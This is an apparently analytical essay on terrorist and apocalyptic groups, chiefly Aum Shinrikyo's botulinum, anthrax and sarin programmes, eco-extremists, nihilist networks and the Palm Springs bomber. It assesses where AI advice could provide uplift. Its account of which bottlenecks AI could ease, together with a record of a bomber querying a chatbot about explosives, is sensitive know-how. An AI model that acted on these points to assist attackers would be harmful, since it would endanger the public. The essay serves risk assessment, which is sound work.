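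### Members, money and scientists

Aum had about 1,300 members in 1987, 4,000 at the end of 1989 and 10,000 in Japan by 1995. It had even more in Russia. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who wrote a book about the sect, gave the Buddhist magazine Tricycle the usual figure of 30,000 followers there and called it strange. Estimates of how many members lived as monks and nuns in 1995 range from about 1,100 to just under 3,000.

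Far fewer people knew about the weapons. According to Bleek, roughly a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the murders and attacks. About a hundred people helped build and run the sarin factory, many of them probably without knowing what it was for.

Recruits who took vows gave Aum everything they owned. Others paid thousands of dollars to drink a vial of Asahara's blood, which he said contained a special kind of DNA. US Senate investigators estimated Aum's resources in 1995 at more than $1 billion, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion. Even the lower figure is very large for a terrorist group, and Danzig and colleagues found that shortages of money or materials did little to hold back Aum's weapons programmes.

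Aum's senior scientists had real scientific training, though not always in the right field. Murai had studied astrophysics and done research at Kobe Steel. Endo had trained as a vet and then studied viruses at Kyoto University. Tsuchiya had a master's degree in chemistry. Nakagawa was a qualified doctor who joined the commune after a year of practice. Fumihiro Joyu, later Aum's best-known spokesman, gave up a job at Japan's space agency after a month.

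These careers complicate Amodei's argument that people able to cause mass death rarely want to. None of these men seems to have joined Aum to kill anyone. They came for yoga, enlightenment or an explanation of some strange experience, and gradually accepted violence under a leader they revered. Even if skill and murderous intent seldom occur together in the general population, a charismatic group can recruit skilled people and then change what they want.

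### Botulinum and anthrax

In early 1990 Asahara ordered Endo and three others to obtain the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, a nerve poison. Buying it from a laboratory collection would have left a trail, so Endo collected soil from a river valley in northern Japan. The group then produced an enormous volume of yellow liquid in home-made tanks. Between March and July it released the liquid 20 to 40 times from trucks with home-made sprayers. Its targets included two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion.

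Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside Aum noticed. One member had already slipped into a tank and nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa tested the liquid on mice, but some died and he could not explain why, so he thought the result was inconclusive. Danzig and colleagues list several possible explanations, including a harmless strain, contamination and a product too weak to matter, without settling on one. Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had the right bacteria.

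In October 1990 the police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about any weapons, but Aum expected a search and destroyed every trace of its biological and chemical work.

Endo started again in 1992 with anthrax, a livestock disease that can kill people who inhale its spores. After someone tried and failed to steal a sample from a laboratory, a sympathiser supplied one, probably from the university where Endo had trained as a vet. It was a harmless strain that vets use in vaccines. Two former members told Danzig's team that everyone involved knew this, though analysts had often put the choice of strain down to a mix-up. They believed that Endo had made it deadly by "genetic engineering". Endo had invited Joyu to look through a microscope to confirm that this had worked. Later genetic tests on material from Aum's 1993 attack showed that it had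 not, and Bleek thinks the group almost certainly lacked the ability to do it.

Aum went into production anyway. In the summer of 1993 members sprayed the material from a building in a residential part of Tokyo. The pump broke down and, in Nakagawa's words, "spouted like a whale". Neighbours complained about the stench, and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Aum moved the work to the countryside and released more from trucks, again without hurting anyone. Several members had accidentally inhaled the material and stayed healthy, which made them suspect it was harmless.

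According to Bleek, Asahara decided that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into a dead end. He turned to chemical weapons, although Endo kept promoting biological ones. Aum used botulinum in two failed attempts to assassinate its enemies, and tried it in a Tokyo subway station five days before the sarin attack on the subway.

### Sarin

Tsuchiya had a small laboratory at the commune near Mount Fuji. In June 1993 Murai came back from Russia and told him that enemies might attack Aum with chemical weapons, so he should learn how to identify them. Tsuchiya read up on the subject in his old university's library, and about a month after setting up his equipment he had made a small amount of sarin. Danzig and colleagues found no evidence that Russians had given him the method, which he had adapted from published literature.

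Murai then wanted sarin by the tonne. Tsuchiya was reluctant, but Aum built a factory at the commune. United Nations experts later valued the factory and its contents at $30 million. Its pipes leaked, and in July 1994 neighbours complained of a strange smell. Aum shut the factory down that December. Danzig's team first believed it had produced a little sarin, but concluded in the second edition of their study that it had produced none. Nakagawa blamed the men in charge, who had tried to copy a laboratory process on a factory scale without knowing how to run a project that size. He also thought Aum would have succeeded within a few more years.

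All the sarin Aum used therefore came from laboratories. Aum's first target, in November and December 1993, was the leader of the rival religion whose headquarters it had sprayed in 1990. The first attempt had no effect. Before the second, a member warned Murai that the truck he had designed would catch fire. Murai ignored the warning, the truck caught fire, and another member nearly died of poisoning.

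On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum used an improved truck to release sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit against the group. The wind carried the gas into nearby flats. The judges survived, but eight other people died. Danzig and colleagues put the number of injured at 200, while *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives about 140 based on the trial records. The police focused on one of the victims, who had weedkiller at home.

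Aum also attacked individuals with VX, another nerve agent. Japan's Ministry of Justice lists the murder of an office worker in Osaka with VX in December 1994. Asahara had wrongly taken him for a spy. Danzig and colleagues include the death in their chronology, but their main account describes Aum's targeted assassination attempts as consistently unsuccessful, as does Bleek.

On 1 January 1995 the news broke that investigators had found traces of sarin near the commune. Aum's leaders ordered all its chemical weapons destroyed, which took until the end of February. In March they learned that the police were about to search their buildings, and the group hurriedly made a new batch of sarin, much weaker than the one used in Matsumoto. On the morning of 20 March five members carried it in plastic bags onto trains that ran under Tokyo's government district, and pierced the bags with umbrellas.

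The Tokyo subway attack killed thirteen people, and a fourteenth victim, whom the gas had left severely disabled, died in 2020. More than 5,800 people received compensation for their injuries, though Danzig and colleagues think only a few hundred suffered serious physical harm. Aum's chemical weapons killed 23 people in total, including eight in Matsumoto and a man in Osaka.

The motive for the subway attack was less apocalyptic than Asahara's prophecies suggest. Danzig's team thinks he wanted a disaster that would confirm his predictions and help him seize power. But the threat of a police search largely determined the timing, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project thinks the attack was more likely meant to disrupt the police.

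Danzig and colleagues argue that the attack would have killed far more people if Aum had kept its earlier, purer sarin or spread the new batch more effectively. Tucker observes in *Toxic Terror*, a collection of case studies from 2000, that an ordinary bombing would probably have killed more people than the attack did. Both judgements are plausible, but neither implies that Aum came close to ending civilisation, which was the scale on which Asahara was thinking.

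### An appetite for exotic technology

The men who led Aum had loved science fiction since childhood, and they took it seriously as a source of ideas for weapons. They talked about giant lasers, plasma guns that would reduce human bodies to atoms, and mirrors miles across that would float in space and burn whatever lay below. Several members went to Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to look for his work on earthquake machines. Others bought a remote farm in Western Australia, hoping to mine uranium for a nuclear bomb.

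Aum acted on some of its plans. It bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and set out to make 1,000 copies of a Russian automatic rifle. *The Anti-Semitism of Japan's Aum Shinrikyo*, published by ICT, an Israeli institute that studies terrorism, adds that members repeatedly tried to get into the plants of large companies to steal military technology. Joyu recalled that at a meeting in early 1993, Asahara told his scientists to read science fiction, let their imaginations run and turn what they saw into weapons.

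Such a group would very likely have taken an interest in AI. Its members wore headsets that supposedly fed Asahara's brainwaves into their heads, and thinking machines were a natural next step. Aum could easily have come to want an AI weapon, but building one would have been hard, because a leading system would have used up much of the group's fortune and required experts it did not have.

Aum's habits also give some reasons to doubt that it would have used AI well. Danzig and colleagues compare Asahara and his scientists, who moved to a new project whenever the work became difficult, to children switching toys in a playground. Aum insisted on making things itself, partly out of secrecy, so it might have distrusted a chatbot on a foreign company's computers and preferred an open-weight model on its own. A man who thought American warnings about germs were a trick might have suspected the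 model's advice too.

Aum spent much of its effort on projects that could not work, including a uranium scheme and an earthquake machine. If it had been able to learn from an AI model why these ideas were hopeless, it would have saved a lot of time, which it could have spent on sarin. That sort of help would not look dangerous to anyone checking the conversation.

### Why the weapons failed

Bleek calls the biological failure "over determined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. If Aum had obtained a dangerous strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves. If they had avoided that, their crude spraying would have made few other people ill. He concludes that Aum's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task. This is only partly reassuring, because a better-run group would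 have only the difficulty to overcome.

Aum's failures came from missing information, missing hands-on skill, bad management and fear of detection. AI would help with some of these problems much more than with others.

Lack of technical literature explains little of Aum's difficulties. Danzig and colleagues found that the group had hardly any trouble getting the literature it needed, and Tsuchiya learned to make sarin mainly by reading. But when something went wrong, the group could not find out why. Endo blamed the sprayers for the anthrax failure, while others blamed the bacteria. Nobody could ask an independent expert without revealing the project.

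An AI adviser could plausibly have helped most here. Members could have consulted it about a failed test at any hour without bringing another person into the conspiracy, and the best models already outperform most specialists at diagnosing faulty laboratory procedures. Its diagnosis would still have depended on what the members could observe and report.

Lack of hands-on skill was a bigger obstacle, and it hindered the biological work more than the chemical work. Danzig's team argues that a chemist of ordinary ability can learn to make a chemical weapon from published work, whereas learning to grow and keep an unfamiliar germ is more like learning a sport or a foreign language. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when he presented the findings, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Endo had studied viruses but was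 working with bacteria, and his skill with them seems to have been mostly theoretical.

Danzig and colleagues give other reasons why chemistry was easier. Industrial chemists are more common than people who know how to grow germs in bulk, the materials have ordinary commercial uses, and a chemist can quickly find out whether a batch has worked. Aum's biologists never knew for certain what they had. An AI adviser might have partly made up for their lack of skill by telling a beginner what to look for and what to try next, but it could not have replaced hands-on practice. Uplift tests are needed to show how much such advice helps.

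Even the chemists lacked practical skill outside the laboratory. The factory needed engineers who had built similar plants before, and Joyu tried and failed to recruit one in Russia. Spraying was a separate problem that neither Endo nor Tsuchiya had trained for. Aum's sprayers clogged, overheated and caught fire, and the wind blew the spray back at the attackers or away from the target.

Aum's weapons work was badly managed throughout. Rank depended on devotion to Asahara, and Endo owed much of his high position to his religious standing and his success at raising money, so his programme continued despite repeated failures. Tsuchiya, the most skilled of the scientists, held a junior rank. When he protested that his superiors had chosen a worse way of making sarin, Murai reprimanded him. Endo's team made tonnes of material without first confirming that it was dangerous. Nakagawa said that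 everything depended on Asahara's mood.

Rosenau argues that a paranoid, fantasy-prone sect is about the worst setting for the scientific judgement such weapons demand. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (2016), Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith likewise blame Aum's failures on uncontrolled fantasy, ideological restrictions on its own engineers, and capricious leadership. The beliefs that made Aum want to destroy the world also made it bad at building the weapons to do it. AI would do little to fix this, since Murai ignored a human expert who told him that the truck would burn.

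Fear of detection hampered Aum's weapons work at almost every stage. Because of it, Endo went to a riverbank for bacteria, and Aum built its own equipment when better models were for sale. Aum also shut down the whole effort in 1990 and destroyed its best sarin in 1995 for the same reason. Yet the police hardly pursued the group, even after the Sakamoto family disappeared and an Aum badge was found in their home. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times (2001) that each crime emboldened Asahara. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure did not deter Aum from seeking weapons but badly disrupted the work, even when Aum had only imagined the threat.

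An adviser cannot hide a stench from the neighbours or stop a police search. But Aum's secrecy also limited the work to a small circle of trusted believers, who got jobs because they were loyal and available. Danzig and colleagues expect any group that seeks such weapons to face the same choice between secrecy and skill. An AI model that could supply the scientific knowledge would make that choice easier, since the group would not need to recruit an outsider who might go to the police. Using one could also expose the group, since the model's developer might notice years of questions about poisons, unless the group ran an open-weight model itself.

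AI would therefore have helped Aum most with diagnosis and expert advice, somewhat with practical skill, and least with the problems its leaders caused. So many separate things went wrong in biology that the program would probably still have failed if AI had fixed one or two of them. In chemistry, Aum already had someone who could make sarin, but it lacked sound engineering and time. If Nakagawa was right that mass production was only a few years off, a modest amount of good advice could have mattered there, provided that Murai took it.

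### Persistence, and the limits of one case

Danzig's team was struck by how often Aum tried again after a failure. The group moved from botulinum to anthrax and then to sarin, replaced the truck that burned with a better one, and continued after accidents poisoned its own members. According to Fox News' *Study*, Danzig said at the launch of the study that people tend to find such groups "almost laughable" when they fail, which he thinks is a mistake. He compares the situation to Russian roulette, in which a run of empty chambers is no guide to the next one.

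Rosenau reads the same history as evidence that biological terrorism is much harder than people had claimed. This is compatible with Danzig's view, because Rosenau is describing how difficult the weapons are to make and Danzig is describing what a patient group may eventually do. Aum's persistence did not help it in biology, though. It was no closer to a working biological weapon in 1995 than in 1990, apparently because its members could not tell why their attempts had failed.

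All of this evidence comes from one strange group. In the early 1990s Japan's police forces were poorly coordinated and worried little about terrorism. Religious organisations had wide freedom, and no law prohibited making poison gas. Danzig and colleagues think that a factory like Aum's would attract attention sooner today. A group that had to work in smaller spaces and less time would probably do worse than Aum did, unless it also made fewer foolish mistakes. We cannot measure from a single case how much of the failure was due to bungling and how much to the difficulty of the task, so Bleek's judgement that they mattered about equally is an informed impression.

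The testimony has weaknesses. Nakagawa and Tsuchiya were recalling events from fifteen years earlier, and each had reasons to shift some of the blame. Tsuchiya rated his own method of making sarin above Nakagawa's and said that the men who overruled him understood nothing about chemistry. Endo might have given a different account. Danzig's team caught the first edition's error about the factory only by going back to its informants, so other errors may remain.

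Aum was also nearly impossible to judge at the time. Danzig and colleagues point out that an observer who knew only about the uranium scheme would have called the group malicious but basically harmless, while one who knew only about the chemical programme would have called it a skilled organisation close to industrial production. After 1995, Japanese journalists spent years looking for the "next Aum" and gave the label to numerous religious groups. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, none of them showed any violent tendencies.

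## Eco-extremist, nihilist and anti-life movements: their writings and attacks

Aum wanted a catastrophe that its own members would survive. Outside religion, some activists, online networks and loners have wished for one that would not spare them, though most have only written about it. Their writings matter because we can't infer from a person's hatred of humanity which weapons they would accept. Someone might want mass death and still refuse to use AI at all, or might ask a chatbot for advice but fear an AI that gave orders.

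### Enemies of humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman connect extreme environmentalism with deep ecology, a school of thought which holds that humans have no special place in nature. Its writers often argue that other living things, and even lifeless natural objects, have value in themselves, sometimes equal to or greater than a person's. Most people who agree take this as a reason to consume less and protect more of nature, but a few have concluded that protecting nature requires human extinction.

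The Gaia Liberation Front, an obscure group, was the bluntest. Its manifesto describes humankind as an alien species, a virus and a cancer, and calls for its removal from the planet. The group does not seem to have harmed anyone. In 1989, a contributor to *Earth First! Journal*, the paper of a radical American environmental movement, went slightly further towards a practical plan with an "urgent" appeal for research on a virus that would eliminate human beings. The writer insisted that the virus harm no other species, since otherwise it would be just another technological fix. The appeal gives humanity a mock-Latin name that includes a toilet joke, so it may not have been serious, and nobody seems to have answered it. It is still revealing about weapons, because the writer disliked technological fixes but asked scientists for one that would spare the rest of nature.

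The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself without hesitating if he could press a button that made millions of people die. The button Torres imagined would kill far more. Linkola wanted a much smaller human population, not human extinction. He made his living as a fisherman and is known for his books, not for violence.

In January 1972 the Chicago police arrested the two leaders of R.I.S.E., college students aged 18 and 19, who planned to put typhoid bacteria into the water supply. Seth Carus, an American specialist in biological weapons, reconstructed the case for Tucker's collection *Toxic Terror*. The pair first wanted to kill almost everyone on Earth and repopulate it with their own recruits, whom they meant to immunise. When they saw how difficult this would be, they limited the plan to the region around Chicago. They grew some bacteria, but the city's routine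 water treatment would probably have made them harmless. Two recruits went to the authorities before the attack could take place, and the leaders fled to Cuba while on bail.

R.I.S.E. had Aum's ambition but not its money, premises or trained scientists. It is also the eco-extremist group that an AI adviser could most plausibly have helped, because its leaders had no objection to laboratories and were students attempting work well beyond their training. Recruits ended the plot by talking, and a group that needs fewer skilled members has fewer people who might talk. But R.I.S.E. wanted recruits as parents of the next human race as well as for their labour, so an adviser could have replaced them only in part.

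AI would be a poor weapon for eco-extremists. They want a planet on which other species flourish, and Kallenborn and Ackerman mention that a superintelligence might extract resources until the Earth was unliveable. An eco-extremist who released an uncontrolled AI would be risking the whole biosphere. That risk would appeal only to someone who was confident of directing the AI, or sure that nature would do better under any ruler other than humanity.

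### Enemies of the machine

Ted Kaczynski hated technology more than he hated people. He had a doctorate in mathematics and made bombs by hand in a Montana cabin. Between 1978 and 1995 his bombs killed three people and injured 23. He chose some victims for their work in computing, including a computer shop owner, whom he killed, and a Yale computer scientist, whom he maimed.

In his 1995 manifesto, Ted Kaczynski warned that people might come to depend on machines so heavily that they would have no practical choice but to accept the machines' decisions. Anyone who took this warning seriously would see a superintelligent machine as the final defeat and would be very unlikely to release one.

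Kaczynski wrote that revolutionaries could not hope to attack the technological system without using some modern technology, and he allowed it for that purpose alone. He was thinking mainly of the mass media, but his argument would apply equally to asking a chatbot for advice. He also saw a danger in using technology, and compared people who hope to use it wisely to an alcoholic with a barrel of wine in front of him.

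His most violent admirers appeared in Mexico in 2011. That August, Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials) sent a parcel bomb that wounded two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. The group said it was fighting nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, and feared that tiny self-copying machines would overrun living things. ITS was therefore trying to prevent one kind of technological apocalypse.

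ITS later dropped Kaczynski's hope of a revolution and turned towards a general hatred of human beings. People in Chile, Brazil and elsewhere claimed attacks under its name. Its claims are unreliable. In 2017 it claimed to have killed a student at Mexico's national university, but a court later convicted her boyfriend of the murder. The attacks for which there is better evidence involved small home-made bombs. They required some practical ability and a willingness to hurt strangers, but far less capability than causing a catastrophe would.

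The change in ITS makes it harder to predict what such a group would do with AI. A follower of the early ITS would bomb an AI researcher for the same reason that the group bombed a university. A follower of the later ITS, who despises humanity and no longer expects to build anything better, has less reason to be selective about methods. Even the early group used email and websites to publish its threats despite its hostility to technology, so the contradiction in using a chatbot probably would not stop such a group either. That hostility is therefore strong evidence that eco-extremists would not build or release an AI, but only weak evidence that they would not consult one.

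### Violence against people who build AI

In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's offices soon afterwards, and prosecutors allege that he had written about the danger of AI wiping out humanity. If they are right about his motive, he was apparently trying to save the human race and was not an eco-extremist like Kaczynski, who wanted to save human freedom and wild nature from industry.

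Such a person is almost the reverse of someone who wants dangerous AI, because he fears extinction enough to try to kill to prevent it. His attack still bears on the tension in eco-extremism, because people who hate technology could copy it. An attacker can find an AI executive's address, and setting fire to a gate takes far less skill than misusing a model. People who already believe that machines are the enemy can therefore act on that belief easily and without using AI.

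Anti-AI violence could still make AI more dangerous by accident. The people who run an AI laboratory's safeguards work in the same buildings as the people who make its models more powerful, and an arsonist could not easily tell them apart. An attack could therefore act as an existential spoiler by disrupting the work that makes AI safer.

### The nihilist networks

In spring 2025, American federal prosecutors began using a new label in court documents, "nihilistic violent extremism". *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (Clifford, 2026) gives the FBI's definition, which covers people who commit crimes in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that come mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. Read literally, this definition is closer to Bostrom's apocalyptic residual than any other police category.

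The FBI applies the label to a varied group of people, many of whom meet on "the Com", short for "the Community", a loose collection of online channels. Its members, often minors, engage in extortion, hoax emergency calls, hacking and violence. A teenager in Texas started one of the Com's best-known networks, 764, around 2021. Its members coerce children into producing sexual images and threaten those who refuse. The FBI also uses the label for No Lives Matter, for Maniac Murder Cult, which began in Russia and Ukraine, and for the so-called True Crime Community, whose members are fascinated by mass killers.

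Some of these networks were influenced by an older movement, the Order of Nine Angles, a neo-Nazi occult group that emerged in Britain in the 1970s. Its texts recommend crime as a means of self-development and approve of "culling", the killing of selected victims. In 2022, an American soldier who followed it pleaded guilty to plotting an ambush of his own unit, having passed on details of the unit's deployment for the attack. The plot depended on his access to that information and required no scientific skill. The movement's long-term goal is a human empire in space, which would be hard to reconcile with human extinction.

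#### Is there such a category?

Clifford, who analyses threats for the security company Recorded Future, thinks the label should be dropped. He argues that officials have lumped together people with different aims because they use the same websites. He also calls the term an oxymoron, because a nihilist believes that existence has no purpose or value, while a violent extremist, by the FBI's definition, is pursuing a goal.

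His objection to the name is weaker than his evidence about motives, since a badly named category can still pick out something real. Most studies of 764 find that its members seek sexual gratification, the thrill of violence and status within the network, with little sign of any social cause. No Lives Matter and Maniac Murder Cult do have a cause. Clifford classes them as neo-Nazi accelerationists, who commit violence to hasten the collapse of society because they expect white supremacists to prosper afterwards. No Lives Matter publicly broke with 764 in 2024, complaining that it cared too much about Satanism and paedophilia and too little about accelerationism. Members of both groups seldom call themselves nihilists and prefer "misanthropic".

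He also cites the shooting of 18 May 2026, when two attackers opened fire at the Islamic Center of San Diego. Several news organisations connected it with nihilistic violent extremism. But a 75-page manifesto, apparently by the attackers, mentions nihilism only once, as a feature of modern society to be fought. Both writers call themselves neo-Nazi accelerationists.

Others find the category useful. In *A Terrorism of Vengeance* (2025), Ware argues that many recent American attacks fit neither a left-wing nor a right-wing label, and that the new label covers school shooters whom analysts have usually not treated as terrorists. On a Lawfare podcast, he acknowledged that the term was already becoming a catch-all. He also distinguishes networks like 764 from the True Crime Community. An article in Just Security defends the label, saying it probably resulted from years of work, and cites a preliminary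 review at the University of Nebraska Omaha that found it would apply to more than two dozen earlier arrests. Sherman (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that experts warn that blanket use of the label would hide other influences, including white supremacy.

The dispute affects any attempt to count would-be destroyers. Adding up arrests under the FBI's definition would suggest that hundreds of people are trying to end society, but Clifford's evidence suggests that many of them are seeking the admiration of a chat group instead. Even the accelerationists want one race to inherit what is left after a society collapses, so they belong with the movements that expect the people they favor to survive.

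#### Cruelty at first hand

Enjoying cruelty is weak evidence that someone wants everybody dead. A member of 764 torments a particular child, watches the result and shows it to others, which requires a living victim and an audience. A pandemic would give the person who started it neither, and would probably kill some of the people he wanted to impress. The Order of Nine Angles would likewise have little reason to have a machine kill for it if killing is supposed to transform the killer.

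Peden's *Nihilistic and Apocalyptic Violent Extremism* describes a broader move from strategy towards spectacle, in which the symbolic effect of an attack matters more than any political result. This makes it unlikely that these attackers would spend years on a secret laboratory, but they could still be dangerous, because a large massacre is a greater spectacle than a small one. ISD's *Recent US perpetrators indicate shift in extremist landscape, rise in nihilistic violence* (2026) summarises a Washington Post interview in which the analyst Cody Zoschak discussed recent attackers who expressed contempt for humanity and a desire to see civilisation collapse. Some of them may have meant it, but people say such things before attacks that take only a rifle, and the words do not show that they would have done any of the work that a worse attack requires.

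The leader of Maniac Murder Cult comes closer to the worrying case. American prosecutors accused him of urging an undercover FBI agent to hand out poisoned sweets to children in New York, and of sending the agent instructions for bombs and poisons. He pleaded guilty in 2025 to soliciting violent crimes and distributing such instructions. His plan combined personal malice with a weapon that kills at a distance, and he relied on manuals and on finding a willing stranger to do the work. An AI adviser could easily have replaced the manuals, but he would still have needed someone to hand out the sweets.

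Unlike the eco-extremists, these networks do not oppose technology. Their members live online and some are competent hackers, so they would probably adopt AI readily. They are also young, quarrelsome and easily distracted, and most would find an AI that helped with extortion or with planning a shooting more attractive than one that could end the world. Clifford has seen members of 764 and similar groups boast that the FBI now treats them as a terrorist threat on a level with al-Qaeda. Warnings about nihilists with apocalyptic AI might flatter them into an interest in such AI that they did not have before.

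### The case against existence

Negative utilitarianism could give a person a moral reason for wanting everybody dead. An ordinary utilitarian wants to maximize happiness minus suffering. In the strong negative version, happiness does not count and the only aim is to minimize suffering. Because there is no suffering when nobody exists, an empty world is at least as good as any other, and better than a happy world that contains even slight suffering.

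Philosophers have mostly treated this as a reason to reject the strong version of negative utilitarianism. Writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Kallenborn and Ackerman invented a character to show what such a terrorist might look like, Dr Louis Therman, who designs a virus to end humanity's suffering. Their academic article notes that apocalyptic sects also talk of destroying the world to save it, but that most of these sects expect a rebirth afterwards, of the body or of the soul. A strong negative utilitarian expects no rebirth and would regard one as a failure.

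The doctrine implies more than human extinction, because animals suffer too. The virus that the *Earth First!* writer wanted, which would kill people and spare everything else, would leave hungry and injured animals suffering. A consistent believer would have to end all life capable of feeling and prevent it from evolving again. A superintelligent machine is one of the few tools that could do this even in principle, so of all the beliefs used to justify destroying the world, this one leads most directly to AI as a weapon. It also gives a careful believer reason to hold back, since a machine powerful enough to end all suffering might instead create new minds that suffer, in far greater numbers than the Earth has ever held.

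Kallenborn and Ackerman found no violent group that had adopted the doctrine. Two years later, a man in California acted on a similar one.

#### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, drove a car bomb to the American Reproductive Centers, a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him, injured several other people, wrecked the clinic and broke windows in nearby buildings. The clinic was closed that day, and its stored embryos were unharmed. Officials called the attack terrorism and said it might have left the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California.

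Investigators attribute the attack to two related beliefs: anti-natalism, the view that people should not have children, and pro-mortalism, the view that it is better for living beings to die soon than to go on living. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's June 2025 press release *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, Bartkus believed that nobody should be born without their consent and that non-existence is best. In a recording on a website he had set up, a speaker investigators believe to be Bartkus calls himself "anti-life" and calls fertility treatment the epitome of the opposite view. News reports at the time also described text on the site expressing hope of ridding the planet of all life.

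His doctrine was not quite that of the benevolent world-exploder, since it appealed to consent. Yet the people near the bomb he set off in a city had not consented to that either. And because he thought life itself was the mistake, his goal would be complete only when nobody was left. Most anti-natalists do not believe this. David Benatar, the best-known philosophical defender of anti-natalism, argues that coming into existence is a harm but denies that people who already exist are generally better off dead.

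Bartkus had help from Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from a Seattle suburb whom he had met in online anti-natalist forums. Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz (2025), in *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, report from the criminal complaint that Park had posted in one of these forums for nearly ten years and had written in 2016 about recruiting people to the movement. His relatives said that he had made pro-mortalist remarks since high school. In March 2025 he was still posting in search of fellow anti-natalists near his home for protests or other in-person meetings, but the post drew no public comments.

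The complaint alleges that Park bought a chemical used in explosives online several times between October 2022 and May 2025. He shipped a large quantity to Bartkus in January 2025, stayed at his home from 25 January to 8 February, and paid for another shipment days before the bombing. Bartkus's relatives told investigators that the two men had been "running experiments" in the garage. The family did not report any concerns. Four days after the bombing, Park flew to Europe, where Polish authorities detained him on 30 May and later deported him to the United States.

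Three days before Park arrived in January, Bartkus asked an AI chat program about explosives. According to the records, he wanted to know how to make the most powerful blast. He was one of several recent attackers who consulted such programs, and his beliefs did not discourage him from using one.

It is unclear how much the program helped. Park had begun stockpiling in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investigators who searched his home found handwritten notes on explosives, one of them similar to the recipe for the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, which killed 168 people. The pair also had two weeks to experiment. Laboratory analysis of the blast site could not conclusively identify what the bomb contained, so it cannot link the bomb to anything the program told Bartkus. The chat records show that Bartkus looked for advice, but not that he needed it. He also had a supplier,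 an experienced correspondent and a private garage.

No court will now test most of this account, because Park died in custody. He had faced up to 15 years in prison on a charge of providing material support to terrorists. *Alleged accomplice in California fertility clinic bombing dies in federal custody* (Mallin and Sarnoff, 2025) reports that staff at a federal jail in Los Angeles found him unresponsive on 24 June 2025. The Bureau of Prisons gave no cause of death (Newsday, 2025). Investigators have also left some questions about Bartkus open, including why he chose that clinic and whether he meant to die.

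He attacked a fertility clinic on a day when it was closed, which was a poor choice if he wanted to kill as many people as possible. If he wanted to prevent births, he failed, because the embryos survived. The case shows that someone can hold a belief that logically calls for everyone's death, ask an AI for help and still choose a local, symbolic target. It also shows how few active members the movement has, since Park had found only one man willing to act with him after almost a decade of posting.

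### The Zizians

The so-called Zizians are as technically educated as the leaders of Aum and far more preoccupied with AI. Outsiders named the group after Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, a transgender woman whom the authorities regard as its apparent leader. Her lawyers say in court filings that she rejects the name and denies that there is a cult, according to *Zizians Cult Linked to Six Deaths Explored in Andy Ngo's Book*, a summary of the book by the news aggregator Head Topics. The members came out of the rationalist community, a loose network centred on the San Francisco Bay Area whose members care a great deal about clear reasoning and the danger that AI will kill everyone. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026) describes them as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal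 rights, gender identity and AI.

Investigators connect the group with six deaths. Two of the dead were members, and the others were a landlord, a border agent and one member's parents.

| Who died | Where and when | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Borhanian, a member | California, 2022 | Prosecutors charged two other members with murder, although the landlord they allegedly attacked, Curtis Lind, killed her |
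| Richard and Rita Zajko | Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Prosecutors charged their daughter Michelle Zajko with murder in June 2026 |
| Curtis Lind | California, January 2025 | Prosecutors charged Maximilian Snyder with murder |
| David Maland, a border agent | Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Prosecutors charged Teresa Youngblut with murder |
| Felix Bauckholt, a member | Vermont, 20 January 2025 | Another border agent shot Bauckholt in the same exchange of fire |

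All the surviving defendants deny the charges. As of February 2026 no case had gone to trial, and seven people were in jail in three states. One of them, Daniel Blank, got out on bail that month. *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) covers his case.

*Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (Keays, 2026) reports that the prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, is certain that Zajko was in the house and arranged her parents' deaths. He does not know who else was involved, and he does not claim to know that she fired the gun. Zajko wrote to the press in 2025 that she had not murdered her parents, and she has suggested in court papers that her father may have killed her mother and himself.

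Youngblut could face the death penalty. In July 2026 the defence argued that there was reason to doubt the official account of the shooting (Keays 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). In September, at the first hearing in the case for more than a year, the judge was dissatisfied with the pace at which the government was sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

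LaSota faces no charge over any of the six deaths. The federal case against her concerns guns and ammunition that she allegedly possessed while a fugitive. She has pleaded not guilty and could receive up to 15 years in prison. In March 2026 the judge ordered an assessment of whether she was fit to stand trial, according to the Associated Press. On 12 November it emerged that she would conduct her own defence, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (Moise, 2026), a Romanian account of the hearing, puts the trial in late January 2027.

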